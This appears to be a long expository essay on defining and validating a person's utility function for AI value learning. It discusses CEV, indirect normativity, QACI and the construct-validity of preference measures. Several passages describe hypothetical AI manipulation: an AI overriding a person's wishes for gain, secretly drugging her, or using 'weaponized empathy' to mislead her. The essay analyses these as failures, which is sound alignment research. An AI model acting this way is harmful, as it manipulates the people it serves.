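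That verdict depends on having the right reward function. Everything she does also fits a reward function that values friends more before the change and the AI more after it. Under that function, she is perfectly rational throughout and has nothing to regret. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's other results, only a normative assumption can rule that function out.

Doubt about which reward function is right may not restrain the AI. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can gain from overriding someone even if it thinks the altered function is very unlikely to be the person's own, as long as that function is easy enough to satisfy. Suppose the assistant could give the smoker a taste worth 900 an evening, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this taste should count. Ten evenings are then worth 0.01 × 9,000 + 0.99 × 10, or about 100, twice what it could achieve with her friends.

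The definition also has no natural baseline for measuring interference. Anyone who isn't perfectly rational already has some regret, so an AI also counts as overriding a person when it fails to correct their mistakes. Suppose the smoker's reward function favours health and she smokes because of cravings. By this criterion, an AI overrides her wishes if it leaves her alone, but not if it secretly drugs her so that she stops. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A designer could add a penalty for interfering with her mind, but its size would depend on how much she values making her own decisions, which is part of the utility function the AI is trying to infer.

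## Can a definition capture what a person would want on reflection?

An AI may manipulate someone and leave her glad of it, so her immediate approval is weak evidence of what she wants. Her approval after reflection seems like better evidence. Philosophers have long asked what a person would want if she were better informed or more reasonable, and a few AI researchers have tried to state the question mathematically.

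### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. If she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A designer could have the AI side with the desire she wants to act on when her first-order desires conflict.

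Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving isn't more truly hers just because it is about a desire. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire, but Watson found this arbitrary. He instead distinguished what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent with the racket but see nothing good in doing so.

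Second-order desires can also be worse than the desires they oppose. Suppose a man who grew up in a strict church loves men and wishes he didn't. An AI following the designer's rule would help him fight that love. Many people would say he would give up the wish if he thought freely about where it came from. They are relying on what he would want after reflection, not on whether the desire is first-order or second-order.

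### Informed desires and ideal advisors

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that we test a person's desires by having her think about the relevant information repeatedly and vividly, at moments when it could affect her. He counted the desires that survive as rational. A smoker who pictures a tumour every time she reaches for the packet may stop wanting to smoke. But vivid thoughts can also destroy harmless desires. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who dwells on how his companions' insides work may no longer enjoy dining with them. And a craving that doesn't depend on any false belief may survive this test.

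Peter Railton and Michael Smith asked instead what an ideal version of the person would *advise*. A fully informed smoker without cravings would have no use for nicotine patches, but she would want the actual smoker to use them. Smith applied the same idea to Watson's squash player. A perfectly calm version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but would advise the actual player to leave the court, because he might lose his temper if he got that close.

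Railton offered his theory as an account of what is good for a person, and Smith offered his as an account of what she has reason to do. Either becomes a definition of a utility function if the advisor ranks every possible outcome. *Indirect decision theory* does this in one line, defining the utility of a world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

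### Could one advisor compare every life?

To advise the smoker's sister on having a child, the advisor needs to know what the sister's life would be like with and without one. To rank everything, she needs to know what every possible life would be like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could learn this. If the advisor lived the lives one after another, she would bring memories of the earlier ones to each new life, so she could never find out what it is like to be Amish and know no other way of living. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but we have no idea how she would react to so many at once. She might even find the sister's actual life so limited that she would rather be dead than return to it.

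Connie Rosati added in 1995 that the advisor must have some character while making the comparison, and that this character will affect what she appreciates. If she keeps the sister's temperament, she may undervalue lives that suit other temperaments. If she acquires a new one, the sister can reasonably ask why she should take a stranger's advice.

An AI could avoid putting all the lives into one mind by modelling each life separately and asking the woman living it to rate it. But it would then face Pettigrew's problem of putting the ratings on a common scale. The objection has much less force for smaller decisions. An advisor can find out whether patches work without living a thousand lives, so ideal advisors are most reliable on questions where the person mainly lacks facts.

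### Why idealise at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies correcting a person's desires. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a watch with a flat battery may be wrong. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. Likewise, if something is valuable for the smoker only because she wants it, it isn't clear why her actual desires need correcting before they count.

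One reason to idealise a person's desires is that otherwise nobody could be mistaken about their values. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this point about a simple moral relativism on which an act is wrong for someone exactly when she disapproves of it. On that view, she is already as morally discerning as she could ever be, and reflection has no purpose. This is a good reason to want a theory that idealises, but Enoch asks whether someone who thinks desires create value is entitled to one.

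Sobel answers that an informed desire is a response to the option as it really is. If the smoker orders soup without knowing it contains something she hates, she wants the soup she imagines. Enoch maintained his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems adequate in the soup case, because the smoker herself would want to be corrected. It doesn't justify making her more patient, more logical or kinder unless she also wants to be those things.

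### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole but starts with an account of one person's wishes.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Suppose we read Fred's mind and find that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. When we work out what Fred would think if he hated less, we find that he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred doesn't include killing Steve for him.

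An AI that applied this reasoning to everything would sometimes reach conclusions that the person couldn't follow. Yudkowsky therefore describes three quantities for the AI to keep track of, while calling them ad hoc:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far her wishes contradict each other, as when she would complain both with a banana and without one.

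The greater these are, the less the AI should act on the extrapolation, and they should weaken a reason to act much faster than a reason to hold back. If our very distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason not to let anyone destroy all cheesecake, but not a good reason to fill our lives with it. If the uncertainty is too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

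This partly answers Rosati. An advisor who has become a stranger can still warn the person, but has little power to direct her life. However, the proposal combines several kinds of improvement that may conflict. The man from the strict church would probably drop his wish to stop loving men if he first learned more about its origins, but he might never see a reason to reconsider it if he first became the man he wishes he were.

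### When the order of arguments matters

Suppose the smoker is deciding whether to keep one cigarette a week, the one she has with her sister on Sundays. She currently values it at −2, compared with 0 for giving it up. There are two arguments that she would find persuasive:

- The ritual argument is that the Sunday cigarette helps keep the sisters close, which is worth a small risk. If she accepts it, the value rises by 6.
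- The suspicion argument is that addicts are good at inventing reasons to smoke, so she should distrust any new one. If she accepts it, the value falls by 1 and she rejects every later argument in favour of smoking.

| Which argument comes first | At the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Suspicion | −2 | −3 | −3 |

In the first case, she already values the ritual when she hears the suspicion argument, so it no longer counts as a new reason. In the second, she hears the ritual argument as the kind of excuse she has learned to expect. Both versions of her have heard the same arguments and know the same facts. Hearing the arguments again wouldn't change either one's mind, so more time wouldn't make them agree.

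A definition that returns a single number has to pick one order or combine the results of both. Averaging the two results gives 0, which means indifference, though neither version of her is indifferent. Giving both orders equal weight is also a choice. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and if the AI picks the order, it can determine what she ends up wanting.

The definition could instead return the set {−3, 3}. That wouldn't settle what to do on Sundays, but it could still be useful, because both versions may agree that she should give up the other 139 cigarettes of the week. The AI could help her do that and let her decide about the last one.

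She could also choose the order of the arguments herself, for instance by deciding to hear the case against smoking first. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to proceed as the person would wish. But she would be choosing the order without having reflected on it, and if she reflected on it first, her choice could again depend on the order in which she considered the arguments.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this is a general problem for theories of idealised values. There are many ways to idealise someone, they may give different results, and often no further fact makes one way correct. Carlsmith thinks people can still learn from what their idealised selves would say, but may have to decide for themselves which of those selves to listen to.

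How often this happens in real people is an open question. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the optimistic hypothesis that there is some utility function to which a person's values would converge if she had the appropriate time and resources for reflection. The smoker's values converge under both orders, but to different values, so the hypothesis is true of her only if "appropriate" already excludes one of the orders.

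### Christiano's indirect normativity

Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying a process that would find the right values instead of listing them. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. (He didn't consider it an adequate solution.) Its three parts are:

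- H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, which the definition picks out by searching for a model that explains measurements of that brain.
- T is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory.
- U is the number between 0 and 1 that results when H has finished working with T.

If H describes the smoker, she could use T to create a pleasant place to live, colleagues to work with and simulations of civilisations. After perhaps millions of years, she and the others would decide what number to return. Because T can run any program, they could also study the AI outside and return a high number if it acts well. Nobody has to run any of this, because the AI only needs to reason about the probable result, just as we can be fairly confident that the smoker would give a low score to a world full of torture.

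Christiano's definition idealises the person's time, computing power and company but doesn't otherwise improve her character. He had to decide how to pick out H, the mathematical model of the person, from the data. He also had to decide what T, the simulated environment, should do if she accidentally starts a program that never ends. Someone also has to choose whose brain to measure.

In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, readers worried about what might happen to her values during all that time. Her first decisions about her surroundings could affect every later one. Christiano added that she would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, which might change how much she thinks hypothetical people matter. Another reader pointed out that if she is partly selfish, she might tell the AI to serve the simulated smoker instead of the real one.

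A different objection shows that a definition can be exact and still useless. Suppose someone replaces the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash, a short code that practically nobody can reverse. With unlimited computing power, one could still recover the measurements by trying every possibility, so U would be the same number as before. But a real AI couldn't learn anything about the smoker from the code, so it couldn't work out from the definition that she opposes torture. The original measurements are easier to use, but it isn't obvious that an early AI could infer her views from them.

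Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sketch a version that relies on questions that should be easier for an AI to answer. The smoker names a delegate she would trust to make decisions for her next, who might be herself after another safe and ordinary week. That delegate names another, and so on until one of them understands enough to judge the distant future. Even if she would accept each short step, many of them together could lead to a result she would reject. The answer about the Sunday cigarette would depend on which argument one of the delegates happened to hear first.

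### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a definition written as computer code, looks for standards of good reflection in the person's own brain. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* explains that the definition assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the method first looks for the decision algorithm that best describes a brain. A good candidate summarises the brain's workings briefly, explains as much of them as possible, has coherent beliefs and chooses effective means to its goals. It also has higher-order utility functions, which evaluate decisions about what to value or how to decide. In the smoker's case, one of these might favour values she would still hold when calm.

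The method then simulates every way the person could develop from now on. It weights each future version by how likely that version is, how well its decisions satisfy the higher-order standards, and how free it is from distortion. Ku counts any change in values as a distortion unless it results from satisfying those standards. Finally, a rule for combining people's interests, which economists call a social welfare function, merges these versions' utility functions into one. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity.

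Ku idealises people by their own standards, and suspects that for most humans these amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together. One reader objected that one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku's definition settles this by each person's own standards, so it inherits any faults in them. If the man from the strict church has a strong higher-order standard against loving men, his future versions who stop loving them will get more weight, unless another of his standards overrules it.

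In the case of the Sunday cigarette, the method would count both versions of the smoker and return a compromise between them. That compromise depends on Ku's choice of criteria for a good decision algorithm, weights and welfare function. The method originally ranked only outcomes, but Ku agreed to have it rank lotteries as well after a reader asked how it would compare a middling outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst.

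### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, whose theorems with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, aims for a definition that is adequate rather than elegant. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he gives each of a person's values a weight w(v), which measures how strongly she holds it. Values can also endorse or reject other values. Armstrong puts the values in some order and adjusts each weight using the values that come before it:

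w′(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ w′(u) e(u, v))

Here e(u, v) is how strongly an earlier value u endorses v, and it is negative if u rejects v. He then averages the adjusted weights over every possible order.

Suppose the smoker gives a weight of 0.6 to the pleasure of smoking and 0.5 to health. She also gives 0.5 to the view that her cravings shouldn't count, which has an endorsement of −1 for the pleasure of smoking. In half of the orders, this view comes before the pleasure and reduces its weight to 0.1, and in the other half it comes later and the weight stays at 0.6. The average is 0.35, so health now outweighs smoking. If Armstrong had always put views about values first, the result would have been 0.1. He chose the averaging rule to avoid circularity when values refer to each other and doesn't claim that it reveals anything deeper.

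The method must also handle questions that a person has never considered. In Armstrong's example, someone may come to oppose liposuction if they first hear it described as lazy people cheating, but approve of it if they first hear it described as efficient people optimising. He would give such a value the average weight it would have across futures in which the person thinks about the matter without undue influence. He calls defining those futures a critical problem that he has yet to solve. He also notes that the person will live in only one of them. The AI might therefore give half weight to a value that the person holds either completely or not at all.

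In a later version, Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her mental models, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". The AI finds them by working out how she would answer simple questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. It groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations and adds them up according to their weights. Her preferences about her preferences then adjust the weights. Any views she has about the method itself can also change how the AI combines everything.

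Armstrong's approach idealises people much less than Yudkowsky's or Christiano's. He gives no direct weight to what someone would want after becoming far wiser, because that situation is so untypical of them. Nor does he let higher-order preferences automatically override other preferences. For the man from the strict church, a strong love for a particular partner could outweigh a weaker wish to be different. But the designer has to choose the questions, the grouping and the weights. Armstrong hopes that many reasonable choices would avoid disaster, even though they would produce different utility functions. Some people might also reject any function that a machine calculated for them, because they don't want to be told what they value.

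### Leake's QACI

Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, proposes to give an AI a mathematical problem whose solution is a good action. The problem includes a function that scores actions. Leake defines this function mathematically as whatever certain people in the real world would decide on, rather than writing it out. The AI would output one action, probably building a better AI, and then halt.

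QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. Suppose the smoker receives a file of random data, called the question, and some days later saves another file, called the answer. The random data makes the first file easy to identify in a mathematical description of the universe. The definition uses what the second file would have contained if the first had held a real question. Her answer can include a new question for another copy of the same interval, so she can use a long chain of intervals to work on a problem that she couldn't solve in one. The last answer in the chain is the scoring function.

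QACI mainly idealises how much time a person has to reflect. The smoker starts each interval in her ordinary surroundings and with her present character, which protects her from some of the changes that might affect Christiano's simulated person. But she can carry over only what she writes down. If she would need years to learn to appreciate classical music, no number of separate weeks will be enough. The order of arguments also still matters. If she accepts the suspicion argument in an early interval, her notes from it will shape how she reads the ritual argument later.

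Leake has to specify how to locate the files, how long each interval lasts and which hypotheses about the universe to include. Whoever runs the scheme has to choose the person and the first question. The scoring function must also be fixed in advance and take no input from the AI, which could otherwise influence it.

### Does Kosoy need a separate step?

Kosoy's protocol, computational superimitation (COSI), has no stage at which the AI makes the user wiser. Kosoy hopes that reflection is already part of the user's policy. An agent with an internal computer, which Kosoy calls a metacognitive agent, learns the results of calculations much as it learns about the outside world. Kosoy speculates that people may reason this way too.

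If so, the smoker's policy includes what she would do after working out that twenty cigarettes a day cost her a holiday every year. Her utility function stays the same while she works this out, because she is only discovering what it implies. An AI with a faster computer could discover more of what it implies. That would cover the parts of Yudkowsky's proposal about knowing more and thinking faster. It also fits Kosoy's view that people's willingness to revise inconsistent choices shows that the inconsistencies aren't part of what they want. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* refers to a "human reflective equilibrium", but only while asking whether Kosoy's monotonicity principle could apply to it. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy wrote that an in-depth analysis of metacognitive agents was still to be done.

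The Sunday cigarette doesn't fit this model well. When an ideal Bayesian agent updates on two pieces of evidence, it reaches the same conclusion in either order:

P(X | A, B) = P(X | B, A)

If arguments were just evidence about what the smoker already wants, their order wouldn't matter. Under the agency measure, either at least one of her responses would have to count as an error, or a more complicated goal would have to account for both responses. The choice would depend on the score, which has no particular connection with which version of her reflected better.

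A more serious worry is that a utility function fitted to someone's conduct will include motives that he would disown. Suppose the smoker's uncle lets flats and believes that he treats all applicants alike. He offers viewings to 60% of those with familiar names and 30% of equally suitable applicants with foreign ones. With a Boltzmann planner and a noise parameter of 1, inverse reinforcement learning gives a familiar name an extra value of

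ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.25

The agency measure could reach a similar result. Suppose "find reliable tenants" takes 50 bits to describe. His prejudice makes him lose good tenants, so a policy of only 700 bits would do as well as he does, and the goal scores 700 − 50 = 650. If "find reliable tenants with familiar names" takes 60 bits and the shortest equally good policy takes 900, that goal scores 840. The measure would then favor the second goal, and an AI that pursued it would discriminate more effectively than he does.

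Suppose that if he counted his own decisions, he would be ashamed and start inviting everyone. He could do this count in his head, and a metacognitive version of his policy includes his response to the result. But he is so sure he is fair that he considers the result very unlikely, so his response barely affects any goal's score, as with the smoker's response to the pill that blocks cues. The measure might instead attribute to him a false belief that foreign names predict unpaid rent, as with the animal that avoided water. A few bits could decide between the two explanations.

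Fred's case is harder for Kosoy because Fred isn't missing any facts about Steve. He could be very good at planning the murder, and that skill would give the goal of killing Steve a high score. His hope of outgrowing his hatred protects Steve only if it has a large weight in the utility function that best fits his policy. Yudkowsky's proposal explicitly extrapolates that hope, but COSI has no step that gives it priority over the hatred. In a discussion of *how is arc planning to use elk*, a commenter raised a similar worry about AI systems that lock in wants people wish they didn't have, including the wish to hurt others to get ahead.

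Some people might still want to hurt others no matter how long they reflected. A definition that included this desire would be accurate about them, and leaving the desire out would mean replacing what they want with what they ought to want. To protect their victims, a designer would need a rule about other people's interests, which a definition of one person's utility function can't supply.

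## What evidence could show that a definition has found what the person wants?

To tell whether a definition is accurate about someone, we have to compare it with a measure of their wants that we already trust, as a nurse checks a new thermometer against one she trusts. Nobody has such a measure for the smoker.

Engineers usually judge a model by how well it predicts new data, and this test can eliminate some definitions. If a definition implies that the smoker will refuse free nicotine patches and she takes them, something is wrong with the definition. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that the test can't distinguish between definitions that fit everything she does. For example, one might say she wants to smoke, and another that she wants to be healthy but cravings distort her choices. To choose between them, we also need assumptions about how wanting something is connected with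 the rest of a person's life.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. An employer can check an aptitude test by seeing whether people who pass it go on to do the job well, but there is no such criterion for how prone someone is to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to observable things and to other constructs. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores fit what the network implies.

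"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives a hypothetical example in which scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In the example, further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think after painful electric shocks (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern, but academic ambition wouldn't.

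We could draw up a similar network for the smoker. If she wants to stop for her health, we would expect her to accept the pill that blocks cues if offered it on a calm evening, to be glad if the kiosk closes, and to care less about stopping if she learns that smoking harms her less than she thought. If she only wants to please her doctor, her interest should fade when she changes doctors. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to a set of very different predictions than to many similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit all of the different ones.

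The network can also include relations between wants. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much she values o for itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value she gets from another outcome x. Take Miriam, who has a flu jab. Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to her and that the jab cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. If she doesn't value the jab for itself, it is worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her. A utility function that gave the jab an intrinsic value of 20 would predict the same choice. But if Miriam learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, the first account implies that she will lose interest and the second that she will still want it.

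The theorems still apply here, because a contrived enough planner could explain Miriam's loss of interest under either account. We rule that planner out by assuming that people stop wanting a means once they know it is useless. Construct validation therefore still needs normative assumptions, but it makes them explicit and uses many together, so a bad one is more likely to show up as a conflict with the others.

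When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the definition, the network or the experiment. Validity is also a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as they define it, and 0.60 with performance on a puzzle that requires some creativity. Squaring each correlation gives the fraction of the variation in test scores that is shared with that measure. At least 16% of the variation is therefore irrelevant, so at most 84% reflects creativity, and the puzzle correlation puts the minimum at very roughly 36%.

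People also have to accept the same network. If one psychologist counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the second may conclude from the same data that a test measures aggression while the first concludes that it doesn't. Researchers who mean different things by what the smoker wants (what drives her, what she would endorse or what is good for her) will likewise disagree about what her answer to the pill shows.

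Cronbach and Meehl's most encouraging example is the thermometer. People first trusted mercury because it rose when things felt hotter. They then found that it gave much more regular results than touch, such as consistent melting points, and physicists eventually explained why. People could then use the thermometer to correct judgements based on touch. A definition of utility might likewise start from ordinary judgements about what people want and later be used to correct them, but it would need to reveal regularities as clear as melting points. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

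### Known goals

A programmer can create a trusted reading by giving an artificial agent a goal and some biases, then check whether a definition recovers the goal from the agent's behaviour, much as Chan and colleagues did with simulated people. Failing this test would be a serious problem for a definition, because the task is much easier than finding out what a human wants. Passing would be weaker evidence, since the programmer built the agent from the same parts that the definition is designed to identify. A harder test would use agents from designers who had never seen the definition, including some agents with no consistent goal.

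Researchers can also give real people a known goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants to play a delivery game. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements of behaviour.) In the version that illustrates the method, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants who had learned the points compared pairs of short routes. An algorithm then estimated the points from their preferences, and the researchers checked how well a vehicle following these estimates would score under the real points.

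The algorithm needs a model of how people compare routes. Suppose the vehicle is 10 moves from its destination. One route goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, which scores −2 points. The other goes three moves in the right direction and scores −3. A person who adds up the points on each route prefers the first. A person who judges routes by regret, meaning how far the decisions fall short of the best ones, prefers the second, because it leaves the vehicle 7 moves from the 50 points instead of 13.

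Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit a chosen model instead of looking for the model that described people best. In one experiment they displayed each route's points or regret beside it, and in another they taught participants to work out the figure themselves. Both methods made people's preferences fit the chosen model significantly better. The rewards inferred from those preferences often improved too, but not always. When participants had learned to add up points, their preferences matched the points-based model more closely, but the rewards that the algorithm inferred from them did comparatively poorly.

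The researchers could detect this only because they had set the rewards themselves. They wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences. Nobody could run the same check on the smoker's real wishes. If a company trains her to answer questions in the way its definition assumes, her answers will agree with the definition. That may be because she has become better at expressing what she wants, because she now wants something different, or only because she has learned which answers fit. The training needn't be deliberate, since changing the wording of the question was enough to shift people towards the chosen model in some of the experiments.

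Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching for intelligence tests. A rise in a pupil's score after coaching counts in favour of the test if her schoolwork also improves, and against it if only the score improves. One could therefore ask whether the smoker's training has changed anything besides her answers. For example, she might regret fewer of her decisions.

### Human judges

People judge what others want all the time, and a definition should at least match their judgments in easy cases. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things he surely cares about. A definition that implied otherwise would almost certainly be wrong. In harder cases people may disagree, as when Evans and colleagues' judges split almost evenly over a walker who usually ate doughnuts.

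Armstrong would use such judgements to build a definition as well as to test one. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann propose basing normative assumptions on that agreement. If the smoker's friends all regard the cigarette she lit after a funeral as a lapse, a designer could accept only planners under which it is an error. Enough judgements like this might leave only a few possible planners.

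If a definition is required to agree with certain judgements, its agreement with them isn't evidence that it captures what the person wants. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about theories, which they say need new data after every revision. The designer would have to set aside other judgements for testing, preferably about different kinds of people and situations.

The judges may also share a prejudice. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would all have considered his helping Jim escape a lapse. What people agree on depends partly on where they live. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of a person's behaviour into aims and errors also contains information about whoever made it, including their culture and personality.

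Two sources can also agree because they rely on the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. If the psychiatrist's ratings agree with a written test, the two probably have something in common, but that doesn't make the ratings the standard for judging the test. The smoker's friends mostly see her smoking and hear her complain about it. If a definition uses the same information, it may agree with them even where they are wrong.

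### Choices and happiness

Measures that rely on different evidence give a better check. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people in the United States about imaginary decisions, such as whether to take a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep or one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Participants said which option they would choose, said which would make them happier, or answered both questions. On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, but agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%. The table shows some of the results for people who answered both questions, excluding students who expected to be equally happy either way.

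| Decision | Would choose the happier option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Sleep or income (patients in a waiting room) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (students) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |

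Nearly all the people whose answers differed about the jobs would choose the higher income while expecting to be happier with more sleep, whereas random slips would have gone in both directions about equally often. These people may have made a mistake or wanted something besides happiness. In support of the second explanation, Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain choices, although a person's own happiness was by far the best single predictor. The researchers say their data can't settle how best to find out what people prefer.

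Some of the agreement may be artificial too. In a telephone survey, 92% of people gave matching answers about sleep and income, but the researchers suspect that some found the questions hard to follow and gave the same answer to both. Respondents were also making hypothetical choices and only predicting how happy they would be.

If someone chooses an option, expects to be happier with it and is happier once she has it, a definition that ranks it low needs a good explanation. The smoker is a harder case because her choices, forecasts and feelings conflict. A high rate of agreement across ordinary decisions doesn't show which of the three to trust about cigarettes.

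### Using only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of which measure reveals a person's true preferences by defining what is better for her in terms of her choices alone. Each choice situation consists of a set of options X and an ancillary condition d. The condition is any feature that may affect her choice but that somebody choosing on her behalf should ignore, such as the order of the items on a menu. If C(X, d) is what she would be willing to choose, then x is unambiguously chosen over y when

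y is not in C(X, d) for any relevant situation in which both x and y are available.

Suppose the smoker can have a fresh cigarette, a stale one or none. On a calm evening she prefers having none, then the fresh one, then the stale one. In front of the kiosk she prefers the fresh one, then the stale one, then having none. She never takes the stale cigarette when she could have the fresh one, so the criterion ranks the fresh one as better for her. It doesn't rank either cigarette against having none, because that choice depends on where she is.

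Bernheim and Rangel proved that rankings of this kind never form a circle, so an AI that makes only changes that count as improvements for her can't lead her back to where she started. They also proved that any criterion that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice she makes in a relevant situation. In simple cases like this one, the criterion ranks one option above another only if her calm self and her craving self agree.

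To rank smoking against stopping, someone has to decide that one of the two situations isn't relevant. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want the justification to be explicit and, if possible, objective. They accept that the choices alone can't show whether a decision made in advance is a better guide than one made at the time. Bernheim has since defended the approach by arguing that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties.

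The criterion can also be used to test other definitions. If a definition gives the smoker a utility function that ranks stale cigarettes above fresh ones, it contradicts every relevant choice she makes between them. This is evidence against the definition, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can make the same mistake in every situation, like a three-year-old who always points at the wrong tray of treats.

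### Asking the person

The most direct test is to ask the smoker whether the utility function the definition gives for her matches what she wants. She couldn't read the whole function, but she could judge a short description of it or a sample of its rankings.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did something similar with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month. In a two-hour interview, participants saw the values the AI had inferred from their chats, the answers it gave when speaking as them, and its explanations. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The AI's predictions of their answers to a 57-item values questionnaire were moderately accurate, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

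The questionnaire is better evidence than the 13 participants who came to believe that AI understands human values, because a participant can believe this without confirming everything the AI inferred about her. A fluent explanation may also be convincing even when the profile is wrong. Yun and colleagues themselves warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses its apparent understanding to mislead people. Showing some participants a stranger's profile and counting how many accept it would be a useful control. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a similar check by offering people the opposite of each rule of consistent choice.

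The measuring instrument may also introduce errors into a profile. In *Value Faces* (2026), a language model reads a person's conversations and rates ten values from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the person shows the opposite of the value. In pilot tests without a "no data" option, models gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed. A smoker who never mentioned Ines could have seemed indifferent to her friends in the resulting profile.

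Rejection can also mislead. The smoker's uncle favours tenants with familiar names but would indignantly deny it. His denial is strong evidence against a definition meant to capture what he endorses, but only weak evidence against one meant to capture what drives his behaviour. Researchers therefore have to say which they are after before they ask him.

The smoker's answer would be the strongest evidence if she gave it before an AI had started advising her. Someone with no stake in the outcome could show her the results of several rival definitions, without saying which was which, and ask her to choose again on other days. If she kept choosing the same one, persuasion or her mood that day would be unlikely to explain her choice.

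### Brains and programs

Someone's reasoning can show what she wants when her behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of tens, but he has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be convinced by his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when that chance was above or below 50%.

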